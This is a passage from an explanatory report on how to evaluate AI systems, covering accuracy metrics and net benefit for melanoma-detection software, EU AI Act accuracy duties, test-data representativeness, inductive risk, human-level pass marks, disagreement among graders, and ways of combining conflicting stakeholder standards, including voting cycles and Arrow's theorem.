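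None of these projects appears to have asked a second, independent sample to produce criteria from scratch. An organisation could do this fairly cheaply by randomly splitting its participants in two and having a different researcher write up each half's criteria. If a hospital did this and both lists included the criterion that a letter shouldn't cast doubt on what patients report, it could be more confident that the criterion wasn't just one patient's complaint or one researcher's interpretation. A criterion that appears on only one list may still be important, so the hospital should show it to the other half before dropping it.

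## Turning criteria into metrics, weights and pass marks

A list of criteria isn't enough to approve or reject a system. Someone still has to decide what to count, how much each type of mistake matters, which cases to test, and what result is high enough. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that each of these four choices involves a value judgement, even if it looks purely technical. Their example is software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Its verdicts are either right or wrong, which makes the value judgements easier to see than in something as complicated as a hospital letter.

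### The EU's duty of "appropriate" accuracy

Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to defend these choices. The AI Act requires these systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't say what level that is. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the European Commission uses "accuracy" to mean a system's ability to do its job, not its share of correct answers, so the right level depends on the intended purpose. It also depends on the state of the art, so a level that is appropriate today may be too low in five years.

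Providers must name their metrics, justify them, and report results both overall and for particular groups of people. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, they must also state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million.

An amendment in July 2026 delayed these duties. According to the law firm Cooley, they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The melanoma software would fall under the later date, but it might escape the duty altogether, because under a proposal described by another law firm, Osborne Clarke, the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's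 *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote in December on simplifying the medical-device rules.

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows an officially adopted standard is presumed to have complied, so the standards matter even though they are voluntary. Anyone looking for the accuracy standard could easily open the wrong draft. In February, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation, still listed prEN 18229-2 as "Accuracy and robustness". By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, listed the same number as "Transparency".

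Accuracy now has its own draft, prEN 18229-4. DIN, the German standards body, lists the project's start date as 4 August 2026 on its page for the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN's page for prEN 18229-2 combines the old title with a description of a standard on transparency. The committee may be able to reuse its earlier work on accuracy, but the first deadline is only sixteen months after the project's start.

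Even a finished standard probably won't specify how many melanomas a provider's software may miss. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the new draft as "not specific to any particular sector". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to set out procedures and leave the value judgements to providers, and ultimately to the authorities that enforce the law.

### Selecting metrics

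Suppose 10,000 people each send in a photograph of a mole, and 100 of them have melanoma. System A finds 95 of the melanomas and raises 1,980 false alarms, while System B finds 80 and raises 495. B has the higher accuracy, meaning the share of all answers that are correct, at 94.9% to A's 80.2%. But a program that always answers "no" would have an accuracy of 99% and find none of the melanomas.

| Metric | System A | System B | Always "no" |
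|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: correct verdicts out of all verdicts | 80.2% | 94.9% | 99.0% |
| Recall: melanomas found out of all melanomas | 95% | 80% | 0% |
| Precision: melanomas out of all alarms | 4.6% | 13.9% | No alarms |
| Correct "no" verdicts out of all "no" verdicts | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Balanced accuracy: average of recall and the share of harmless moles correctly cleared | 87.5% | 87.5% | 50% |

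Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a real app whose makers claimed "99.8% accuracy". The news headline they cite adds "in ruling out cancer", which suggests that the figure is the share of "no" verdicts that are correct, rather than overall accuracy. System B also scores 99.8% on that metric, although it misses a fifth of the melanomas. So the claim could be true and still mislead a patient who thinks it means the app misses two melanomas in a thousand.

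Accuracy counts all errors equally, so a missed melanoma, which can kill someone, lowers the score no more than a false alarm, which usually means anxiety and an unnecessary appointment. Recall doesn't count false alarms, and precision doesn't count missed melanomas.

Balanced accuracy gives melanomas and harmless moles equal total influence on the result. Because there are 99 times as many harmless moles, each melanoma counts 99 times as much as each harmless mole. That weight depends on how rare melanoma is among these people, not on how bad it is to miss one. If 200 of the 10,000 people had melanoma, the weight would drop to 49, although each missed melanoma would be just as dangerous.

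Researchers also often use AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random melanoma a higher risk score than a random harmless mole. AUROC is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't help anyone choose the risk score at which a model should flag a mole. Systems A and B could be the same model on a cautious and a less cautious setting, in which case they would have the same AUROC.

### Balancing the metrics

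A health service that cares about both recall and precision has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. It could combine them in an *F-score*, where a higher β gives more weight to recall:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

People often describe β = 2 as treating recall as twice as important as precision. With that setting, B still scores higher than A, 0.41 to 0.19, and A only moves ahead when β reaches about 8.6. That threshold would be hard to guess from the formula, and its meaning would be hard to explain to a patient. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues similarly object that β doesn't change the balance in a simple way and that an outsider would struggle to work out what values an F-score contains. They consider a weighted sum clearer.

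*Net benefit* is a weighted sum whose weight has a plain meaning. It is the main quantity in decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006 for judging medical prediction models. The method starts from a question a patient or doctor can understand: what is the lowest risk of melanoma, *p*, at which a referral to a dermatologist would be worth it?

Suppose the answer is 1%. If 100 people each have a 1% risk, referring them all will on average find one melanoma and send 99 healthy people to the dermatologist for nothing. Since this is only just worth it, finding one melanoma must be as good as 99 false alarms are bad. So each false alarm cancels out 1/99 of a melanoma found, and in general it cancels out p/(1−p). With TP for the number of melanomas found (true positives), FP for the number of false alarms (false positives) and n for the number of people,

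$$\text{NB} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At p = 0.5%, for example, System A's net benefit is 95/10,000 − 1,980/10,000 × 0.005/0.995, which is 0.0085. This is as good as finding 85 melanomas among the 10,000 people with no false alarms.

| | Net benefit at p = 0.5% | At p = 1% | At p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | **0.0085** | **0.0075** | −0.0009 |
| System B | 0.0078 | **0.0075** | **0.0054** |
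| Refer everyone | 0.0050 | 0 | −0.0421 |
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is better for someone who would accept a referral at a melanoma risk of 0.5%, and B is better for someone who would accept one only at 5% or more. For the second person, A is worse than having no system. A and B tie at a threshold of 1% because A finds 15 more melanomas than B and raises 1,485 more false alarms, which is 99 for each extra melanoma.

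The other metrics also correspond to particular values of p in the formula. Accuracy ranks systems in the same order as net benefit with p = 50%, so choosing by accuracy means choosing for someone who would accept a referral only if their chance of having melanoma were at least 50%. Balanced accuracy corresponds to setting p equal to the share of people who have the disease, here 1%, which is why A and B tie on it.

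A health service may not need to settle on an exact value of p. In decision curve analysis, evaluators plot each system's net benefit over a range of p. Here B is better than A at every value above 1%, and better than referring nobody up to about 13.9%. If the patients and doctors all give answers between 2% and 10%, they should all choose B even though they disagree about p. If their answers lie on both sides of 1%, the health service has to find a way to combine them.

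Net benefit counts all melanomas equally, though missing one that has begun to spread is worse than missing one that a doctor could safely catch next year. It also doesn't account for clinic capacity. System A would send 2,075 people to dermatologists and B would send 575, so if the clinics can see only 1,000, A's extra referrals would make everyone wait longer, including the people with melanoma. The choice of p also depends on what a referral involves. Someone who would have a mole cut out only if the risk of melanoma were at least 5% might accept a referral at 0.5% if a dermatologist only needed to look at a better photograph.

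Another option is to report each metric separately and set a pass mark for each. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour separate reporting because it shows outsiders information that is lost in a combined number, but they point out that whoever sets the pass marks is then balancing the metrics against each other. If a health service requires a system to achieve 90% recall and correctly clear 90% of harmless moles, both A and B fail. If it lowers the recall mark to 80%, B passes. Strict pass marks can also give strange results, such as rejecting a system that finds 89% of melanomas without any false alarms. A provider can avoid most of these problems by publishing the four raw counts (melanomas found, melanomas missed, false alarms, and harmless moles cleared), since anyone can then calculate net benefit for their own p.

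### Finding out someone's p

The simplest method is to ask people how many needless referrals they would accept to find one melanoma. Someone who says 99 has a p of 1%, and someone who says 19 has a p of 5%. But many people can't answer such a question with any confidence. *Metric elicitation*, which Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, introduced, instead asks people which of two sets of results they prefer. It works like a game of guessing a number, in which each answer removes part of the range:

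1. Build a model that estimates each patient's risk of having the disease.
2. Choose five evenly spaced settings from the range of possible values of p. In the first round, these raise an alarm at a risk of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.
3. Work out from test data how many cases each setting finds and misses, and how many false alarms it raises.
4. Show the person the results of neighbouring settings side by side, which makes four pairs, and ask which they prefer in each.
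5. Keep the half of the range around the setting they like best, and repeat until the range is narrow enough. Its midpoint is the estimate of p.

This works because the best setting for someone whose threshold is p is to raise an alarm whenever the risk is at least p. The further a setting is from p, the less they should like its results, so their answers indicate which part of the range contains p. Each round halves the range, and Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no other method can use substantially fewer comparisons.

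The proof depends on several assumptions. People must care only about the numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts, not, for example, about who gets the wrong ones. In the simplest version, the thousandth false alarm must be as bad as the first. The model's risk estimates must be good, and risks must vary smoothly between patients instead of falling into a few clumps. People may give wrong answers only when the two options are almost equally good to them. Hiranandani and colleagues also cover some ratio metrics, such as F-scores, and *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) extends the approach to more complicated metrics, including ones that take fairness into account.

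Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method only on simulated preferences. It worked well on artificial data and on a dataset of 19,020 cases, but it often failed to reach high precision on a dataset of 569 breast cancer cases. With so few cases, many neighbouring settings give the same results, so the person has nothing to compare.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, were the first to try metric elicitation with people. Ten participants compared results for software that diagnoses breast cancer until the range of possible weights was narrower than five percentage points, which takes five rounds, or 20 comparisons. Their final weights, read as values of p, ranged from about 3% to 36%. At 3%, finding one cancer is worth about 31 false alarms, and at 36% it is worth fewer than two. All ten thought a missed cancer was worse than a false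 alarm, but none could confidently say how much worse, and they agreed that comparing results was easier than putting a number on it.

Ali and colleagues then asked each person to choose one result from each of 15 random pairs. The elicited weights predicted 73% to 100% of each person's choices, and more than 85% for nine of the ten people. This is promising but, as they acknowledge, hard to interpret because they had no other method to compare it with. Many random pairs may be so unequal that any sensible weights would predict the choice. The participants were all between 25 and 28, and none reported more than some knowledge of healthcare, so the study provides little evidence of what doctors or older patients would choose.

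A health service that used this method for melanoma would have to change it. Ali and colleagues showed results per 100 patients, which would hide the difference between A and B, since both find about one melanoma in every 100 people. Results per 10,000 would show the difference. The final range of five percentage points is also too wide, because the choice depends on whether p is above or below 1%. Narrowing it to a quarter of a point would take nine rounds, or 36 comparisons, but fewer if the service started from a smaller range, such as 0% to 10%.

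The participants also said it would have helped to have a description of how each error affects a patient. Without one, some of their differences may come from different guesses about what happens after a false alarm. Asking people directly whether they prefer A or B would be a better check than random pairs. If someone with an elicited p of 5% chooses A, either the estimate is wrong or they care about something the counts leave out.

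### Harms that people won't trade

Some people object to weighing these errors against each other at all, because they think no number of wasted appointments is as bad as a death. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that multiplying one type of error by a fixed factor assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against a healthcare system's efficiency, which is ethically controversial.

Taken strictly, this would require the health service to refer all 10,000 people, because any other policy could miss someone. Very few people would want that, partly because false alarms can also do serious harm. They take up appointments that people with cancer need, and some lead to surgery, which occasionally goes badly wrong. So missed cancers and false alarms both carry a small risk of death, and both risks remain even if we refuse to compare them.

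The objection is more convincing against using the same rate for everything. Someone who chooses B over A accepts 15 more missed melanomas to avoid 1,485 false alarms, but this doesn't commit them to letting patients die whenever it would save enough money. They may have been thinking only of the waiting list. A health service can respect this by first setting limits, such as a minimum recall for every group of patients, and then using net benefit only to choose between systems that meet them. It would still have to justify the limits, since a higher minimum recall usually means more false alarms.

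### Measuring on representative data

Test results predict results in use only if the test cases resemble the real ones. Melanoma is rare, so a developer might collect 100 photographs of melanomas and 100 of harmless moles. On this test, System A would find 95 of the melanomas and raise 20 false alarms, so its precision would be 83%, compared with 4.6% among the 10,000 people. The system is the same in both cases, but a doctor who had read the test report would expect most alarms to be real, when about 19 out of 20 are false.

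The mix of patients can also reverse the choice between two systems. Suppose a clinic sees only high-risk patients, of whom 5% have melanoma, and each system still finds the same share of melanomas and clears the same share of harmless moles as before. Among 10,000 of these patients, A would find 75 more melanomas than B and raise 1,425 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra melanoma, compared with 99 in the general population. A doctor with a p of 3%, who accepts about 32 false alarms for each melanoma found, should therefore choose B for the general population and A for the clinic.

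Deciding which differences between patients the test must cover is also a value judgement, because the test can't cover them all. Melanoma looks different in different populations, so developers often use *stratified sampling*, which keeps the shares of chosen groups the same in the test data as in the whole dataset. This only helps if the dataset includes enough people from each group. With two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands there are 40 combinations, so 100 melanomas would give two or three for each. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that developers may get the share of each characteristic right but not the combinations. They could then miss that a system works badly for black women, for example, even if it seems to work for women and for black patients overall.

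Suppose ten of the 100 melanomas are in people with dark skin, and A finds seven of those and 88 of the other 90. Its overall recall is still 95%. Its measured recall for people with dark skin is 70%, but with only ten cases the true figure could plausibly be between 40% and 89%. The provider could collect more cases, restrict the intended purpose, or publish the wide range and let buyers decide. If it reported only the 95%, patients with dark skin, for whom the test has the least data, would bear the risk without being told.

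Small decisions about how to split the data also affect the score. If some of a patient's photographs are in the training data and others are in the test set, the model may do well partly because it was trained on pictures of the same patient's skin. Keeping all of a patient's photographs in the same set gives a better estimate of performance on new patients, but makes other features, such as the type of camera, harder to balance.

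Evaluators often estimate uncertainty by *bootstrapping*. They draw many new test sets at random from the original one, allowing the same case to appear more than once, and see how much the result varies. This shows how much the result depends on which cases happened to be in the test, but it can't predict how the system would perform in a hospital whose patients or cameras are unlike any in the original data.

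### How much evidence is enough

Even a good test leaves some doubt. If A finds 95 of 100 melanomas, its true recall is probably between 89% and 98%. Suppose the health service requires 90%. The result is above that, but the bottom of the range isn't, so someone has to decide whether A passes.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this can't be a purely factual decision. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how strong the evidence must be, and that should depend on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. By the same reasoning, a health service should want better evidence about A if the software will replace dermatologists than if a dermatologist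 will still look at every mole.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave it to others to act on that. The same hypothesis can matter for many decisions, and a mistake is more serious in some than in others, so there is no single level of evidence at which a scientist should accept it. An evaluator who started with no opinion about A's recall could report about a 95% chance that A's recall is above 90%. One buyer might be satisfied with that, while another might insist on 99% and pay for a larger test.

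This is good advice for anyone whose results will reach several buyers, but it doesn't remove every value judgement from the evaluator's work. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept that the probability is correct. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 95% confident of something is different from accepting a further claim about one's own confidence. The 95% figure still depends on treating the test cases as representative and their labels as correct, and the evaluator had to decide when the evidence for both assumptions was good enough.

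Heather Douglas developed this point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using the example of experiments on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver at different times disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours risks too much regulation, and not counting them risks too little, so the consequences of error matter before anyone calculates a probability.

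Labels for moles can raise the same problem. Suppose experts disagree about ten of the 100 melanomas, and B missed eight of those ten. If the evaluator leaves out all ten as unclear, B has found 78 of 90, and its recall rises from 80% to 87%. Jeffrey's advice would be much easier to follow if the evaluator published both figures.

Evaluators still may not report whatever result they would like. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* summarises the limit that Douglas later proposed: values may help to decide how much evidence is enough, but may not directly decide which claims to accept. A health service that badly needs the software can argue for a lower pass mark or a smaller test, but its need is not evidence that A found a melanoma that A in fact missed.

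### "As good as a human" as a pass mark

The most popular way to set a pass mark is to require the system to do at least as well as people. This seems to avoid the question of how much harm is acceptable, since it asks only that things don't get worse. But the evaluator has to choose the people. Suppose family doctors and dermatologists examined the same 10,000 patients, with these invented results:

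| | Melanomas found | False alarms | Net benefit at p = 1% | At p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 1,980 | 0.0075 | −0.0009 |
| System B | 80 | 495 | 0.0075 | 0.0054 |
| Family doctors | 70 | 200 | 0.0068 | 0.0059 |
| Dermatologists | 90 | 400 | **0.0086** | **0.0069** |

Neither system is as good as the dermatologists. Both are better than the family doctors at p = 1% but worse at p = 5%, so whether they count as "better than a family doctor" depends on how someone decides to balance the errors. System A does find more melanomas than the dermatologists, which a vendor could truthfully advertise as beating the experts.

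The most relevant people to compare a system with are usually those whose work it would replace. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a dermatologist only if their family doctor notices something suspicious. Software that replaced the yearly checks would have to do better than dermatologists. A lower level of performance might be enough if it only supplemented visits to the family doctor, or only decided who sees a dermatologist soonest. For people who would otherwise see nobody, the comparison is with doing nothing, and any system with a clear net benefit would be an improvement.

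There are also reasons to ask for more than human performance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention that an AI system's decisions can be hard to contest. A widely used system can make the same mistake everywhere, whereas a second doctor may notice a melanoma that the first overlooked. For the hospital's letters, matching the doctors would mean getting 98% right, but even the manager wants 99%.

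The result also depends on who judges the comparison. If the correct answer for each mole is whatever three dermatologists agree on, a system that finds a melanoma they all missed loses a point for it. No system could beat those dermatologists on this test. Laboratory examination of the removed mole is a better reference, but doctors usually remove only moles that look suspicious. If neither the doctors nor the system suspects a melanoma, it may never enter the data, and both will seem better than they are.

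Results against a human standard can change quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, and the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same index in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

An agent doesn't have to reach 100% to be as good as a human, because another human wouldn't reach 100% either. Suppose a second freelancer, just as skilled as the first, did all the same projects, and graders considered the two results equally good in 20% of cases. The second freelancer would win about half of the rest, and so would be at least as good on about 60% of projects. That would be a fairer pass mark than 100% for an agent meant to replace an average freelancer, and evaluators could measure the actual figure by paying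 for a second set of human work.

For a particular client, the pass mark can come from costs instead. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, while having an agent try it and an employee check the result costs $70. If the employee rejects the work, the client hires the freelancer after all. With a success rate of 2.5%, the average cost is $70 + 0.975 × $600 = $655, so hiring the freelancer directly is cheaper. At 41.3%, the average falls to about $422. The client breaks even at about 12%, well below human level, provided that the employee spots all the bad work and the delay does no harm. Even at the 41.3% success rate, a client who used the work unchecked would get something worse than the professional's on 59% of projects.

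## Handling standards that conflict

Patients who would accept 200 false alarms to find one more melanoma should choose System A, and doctors who would accept only 20 should choose System B. A health service that can buy only one has to deal with that conflict. But people who share a standard also give different verdicts, because they misread a case or lack information. So the service should first find out how much of the disagreement comes from the standards.

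### How much informed judges disagree

For OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians also decided whether AI answers met the written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians graded the same answer by the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians said "met" 77% of the time overall. Two people who said "met" at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a huge margin.

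Little of the disagreement arose because some physicians were stricter than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular answer and how each physician read it.

Even the 2.4% can matter, because it means one physician's pass rate typically differs from the average by six or seven percentage points. If a single physician graded a whole system, that difference could decide whether the system reached a pass mark of 80%. Dividing the work equally among 20 physicians would reduce the typical error from this source to about 1.5 points. Disagreement about single answers therefore needn't change the verdict on a system if there are enough graders.

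Adding more graders doesn't help if whole groups hold different standards. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides data for studying such differences in judgements of safety. The team used 350 conversations, in many of which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They had 123 people in the United States, from several age and ethnic groups, rate every conversation for harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. After removing 19 people for poor work, they had 104 ratings per conversation, whereas most projects collect three to five.

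Collecting many ratings of each conversation reveals disagreements that a small panel would hide. If 40% of people consider a conversation unsafe, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe about 32% of the time, so the official label depends on who happened to be on the panel.

Aroyo and colleagues also compared how much the raters within each ethnic group agreed with each other. Latino raters agreed most by a standard measure of reliability, but White raters agreed most by two other measures, including the share who gave the most popular answer. An evaluator who calls one group "more consistent" should therefore say by which measure. These comparisons don't show how far apart the groups were, and each group had only 13 to 25 members.

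Larger studies show that a model's ranking can depend on who judges it. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to pairs of models and choose between them. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

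Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still came first overall, so a company serving the general public would have had a clear choice. A company making an app for American students might have chosen differently, because young Americans put Magistral Medium first. The differences in rank probably exaggerate the differences in opinion, since many lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores and a small change in score could move them several places. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which recruits participants for studies like this one and benefits if people believe that careful recruitment matters.

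Language may matter even more than age. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) on 52 models. Grok-4 was among the top five overall, but came last when they counted only votes on prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. A group needed only 50 votes to get its own ranking, however, so some extreme results may depend on very few votes.

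Replacing an AI judge can change how models rank, just as replacing a group of people can. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), on marketing ideas, reports that changing the judge often reordered the models.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to let evaluators choose whose labels count. It starts from a dataset in which people from different groups have labelled the same kind of material, such as online comments. The evaluator decides how many seats on a jury each group gets. The software then fills those seats with people from the dataset, predicts how each would label a new example, and repeats this with other juries. The final verdict is the median of the juries' average labels.

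Suppose 70% of one group would call a comment harmful and 20% of another would. A jury with nine members from the first group and three from the second would cast about seven votes for "harmful" on average. If those numbers were reversed, it would cast about four, so the majority would probably go the other way. Jury learning makes the choice of jurors visible, whereas an ordinary majority label gives the most weight to whichever group supplied the most raters. But the jurors are predictions, so they can't explain their votes or change their minds after hearing a good argument.

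### Separating error, ambiguity and values

Evaluators can find out how much disagreement comes from slips by having people judge some cases again a few weeks later, without seeing their first verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't do this for HealthBench because no physician had graded the same case twice. They cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

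Suppose two doctors disagree about 22% of the hospital's letters, and each reverses their own verdict on 10% of them. If the slips are independent, two doctors with exactly the same standard would also disagree about 10% of letters. The remaining disagreement comes from lasting differences. Because a slip sometimes hides such a difference, the estimate is slightly more than 12%:

$$\frac{0.22 - 0.10}{1 - 2 \times 0.10} = 0.15$$

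So the doctors really disagree on 15% of the letters. But the calculation can't show whether they differ in what they know, how they interpret the criterion, or what they value.

Missing information seems to be an important cause of disagreement between graders. In a separate group process, physicians had sorted some HealthBench conversations by type of uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas found that graders split in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or had unclear wording. They split in only 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians who don't know the right treatment can still agree that an answer should acknowledge the uncertainty.

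This suggests that evaluators should complete their test cases before they look for a conflict of values. But doing so won't remove most disagreement, because the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation. Test cases can also give people too little to judge. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, possibly because ordinary conversations rarely test those qualities.

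Discussion can help to identify the remaining causes, provided that people give reasons for their verdicts.

| Cause of the split | What usually happens | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The person reverses the verdict when they see the case again | Use more graders |
| Missing information | People agree once they have the missing fact | Complete the test case |
| An unclear criterion | People agree about the output but read the wording differently | Rewrite the criterion and regrade |
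| Different knowledge | One person points out something, and the others change their verdicts | Correct the grades and record the reason |
| Different values | People accept the same facts and wording and still disagree | Combine the standards or report them separately |

Voting before evaluators discuss their verdicts would remove some of the most useful ones. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, describe an evaluator who notices a privacy risk because she knows about other datasets that an attacker could combine with the system's output. Her colleagues see no problem because they don't know about those datasets. If they all work alone and the majority decides, her discovery will look like an outlier.

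Discussion can also create false agreement, especially when a junior doctor would have to contradict a consultant to disagree. People should therefore write down their verdicts privately before and after they talk. If someone changes a verdict but can't say what convinced them, the evaluator should keep both verdicts.

Asking raters for reasons also makes it safer to exclude some of them. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who showed signs of poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. Most raters who did that had probably stopped reading, but someone who sincerely believed that none of the conversations was unsafe would have given the same labels.

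### Four ways to combine two standards

Suppose the hospital wants a chatbot that explains test results to patients. It has completed its test cases, clarified its criteria and let everyone discuss their reasons, but a conflict remains. System X scores 90 out of 100 on correctness and 60 on clarity, and System Y scores 75 and 85. Experts weight correctness at 0.8 and clarity at 0.2, while lay users weight them at 0.3 and 0.7. By the experts' standard, X gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84.

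| | Experts' score | Lay users' score | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | **84** | 69 | 76.5 | 69 |
| System Y | 77 | **82** | **79.5** | **77** |

*Averaging the groups* favours Y. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes ranking AI systems by average score as implicitly utilitarian. Utilitarians add up everyone's benefit, so a large gain for one group can make up for a loss to another. Here the lay users' 13-point preference for Y outweighs the experts' 7-point preference for X.

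That comparison assumes that a point means the same to both groups. If a point on the experts' scale represented twice as much benefit to patients as a point on the lay users' scale, the experts' preference would count as 14 points and X would win. The scores don't show how the two scales compare, so the hospital would need to find out what a loss of ten points means in practice, such as how many patients misunderstand their results.

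*Protecting the worst-served group* means choosing the system whose lowest group score is highest. This also favours Y, by 77 to 69. The rule prevents a high average from making up for one group's low score, but it ignores every score except the lowest. A system that scored 99 with experts and 76 with lay users would lose to Y by one point, even though its average would be eight points higher. The rule also compares points across groups, since 77 is an expert score and 69 is a lay one.

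*Setting a minimum* gives the opposite result. If the experts require at least 80 on correctness, only X qualifies. A minimum suits cases where one quality can't make up for another. In a weighted sum, Y's clarity compensates for its errors, but it may make those errors more harmful, because a patient is more likely to believe a wrong result that is explained clearly.

A minimum needs a good justification and good measurements. If Y's 75 comes from answering 150 of 200 test questions correctly, its true score could plausibly be from 69 to 81, so Y might meet the minimum. Lay users could also ask for their own minimum. If they required 70 on clarity, X would fail too, and the hospital could rightly conclude that it has no acceptable system.

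*Voting* only requires each group to say which system it prefers, so nobody has to compare points. X and Y tie if each group gets one vote, but if each person gets one, the larger group wins, which would usually be the patients.

The hospital has good reason to start with minimums, each set by the group with the best claim to decide that part of the standard. It can then choose among the systems that qualify by averaging the scores or by protecting the worst-served group. This resembles the earlier advice to set limits on harms that people won't accept in exchange for benefits before comparing systems by net benefit.

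### Majority cycles

With three systems, voting can fail to produce any winner. Suppose System Z scores 65 on correctness and 75 on clarity, and that Z is the fastest, X the second fastest and Y the slowest. Using the weights above, the experts give X 84, Y 77 and Z 67, while the lay users give Y 82, Z 72 and X 69. A third group, the clinic's managers, cares only about speed.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
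|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | X | Y | Z |
| Lay users | Y | Z | X |
| Managers | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three groups prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Whichever system the hospital buys, two groups would rather have the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They also give power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the groups first choose between X and Y, and then between the winner and Z, they end up with Z, but starting with Y and Z leads to X.

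The cycle depends on the third criterion. If all three groups judged only correctness and clarity, and differed only in how they weighted the two, there would be no cycle. We could order the groups by how much weight they give correctness, and the middle group would be on the winning side of every vote.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated performance measures as voters and found cycles in real data. On a test of formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and output length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and output length. The researchers found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in the same benchmark.

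Searching enough combinations will turn up a cycle almost anywhere, so it is more useful to know how often ordinary comparisons produce one. Gordienko and colleagues tested nearly 200,000 combinations of models, measures and subjects, and majority voting among the measures gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of them. The ranking was always consistent when all three measures were of accuracy, but only 81% of the time when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. Cycles are therefore most likely when the voters' standards differ widely, as stakeholders' standards often do.

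When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, the evaluator can shortlist the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from another collection, 40 gave a consistent ranking, 21 gave only a winner, and 18 gave only a shortlist. In the hospital's example, the shortlist would contain all three systems, so the hospital would need a method other than a vote, such as setting a minimum for correctness.

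### Arrow's theorem and benchmarks

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) that no better voting rule can completely solve this problem. If there are at least three systems and at least two groups, no method of turning the groups' rankings into an overall ranking meets all of these conditions:

- *Universal domain:* the method works for every possible combination of rankings.
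- *Consistency:* the result is always a complete ranking without cycles.
- *Pareto:* if every group prefers one system to another, that system is also higher in the overall ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the overall order of two systems depends only on how the groups order those two.
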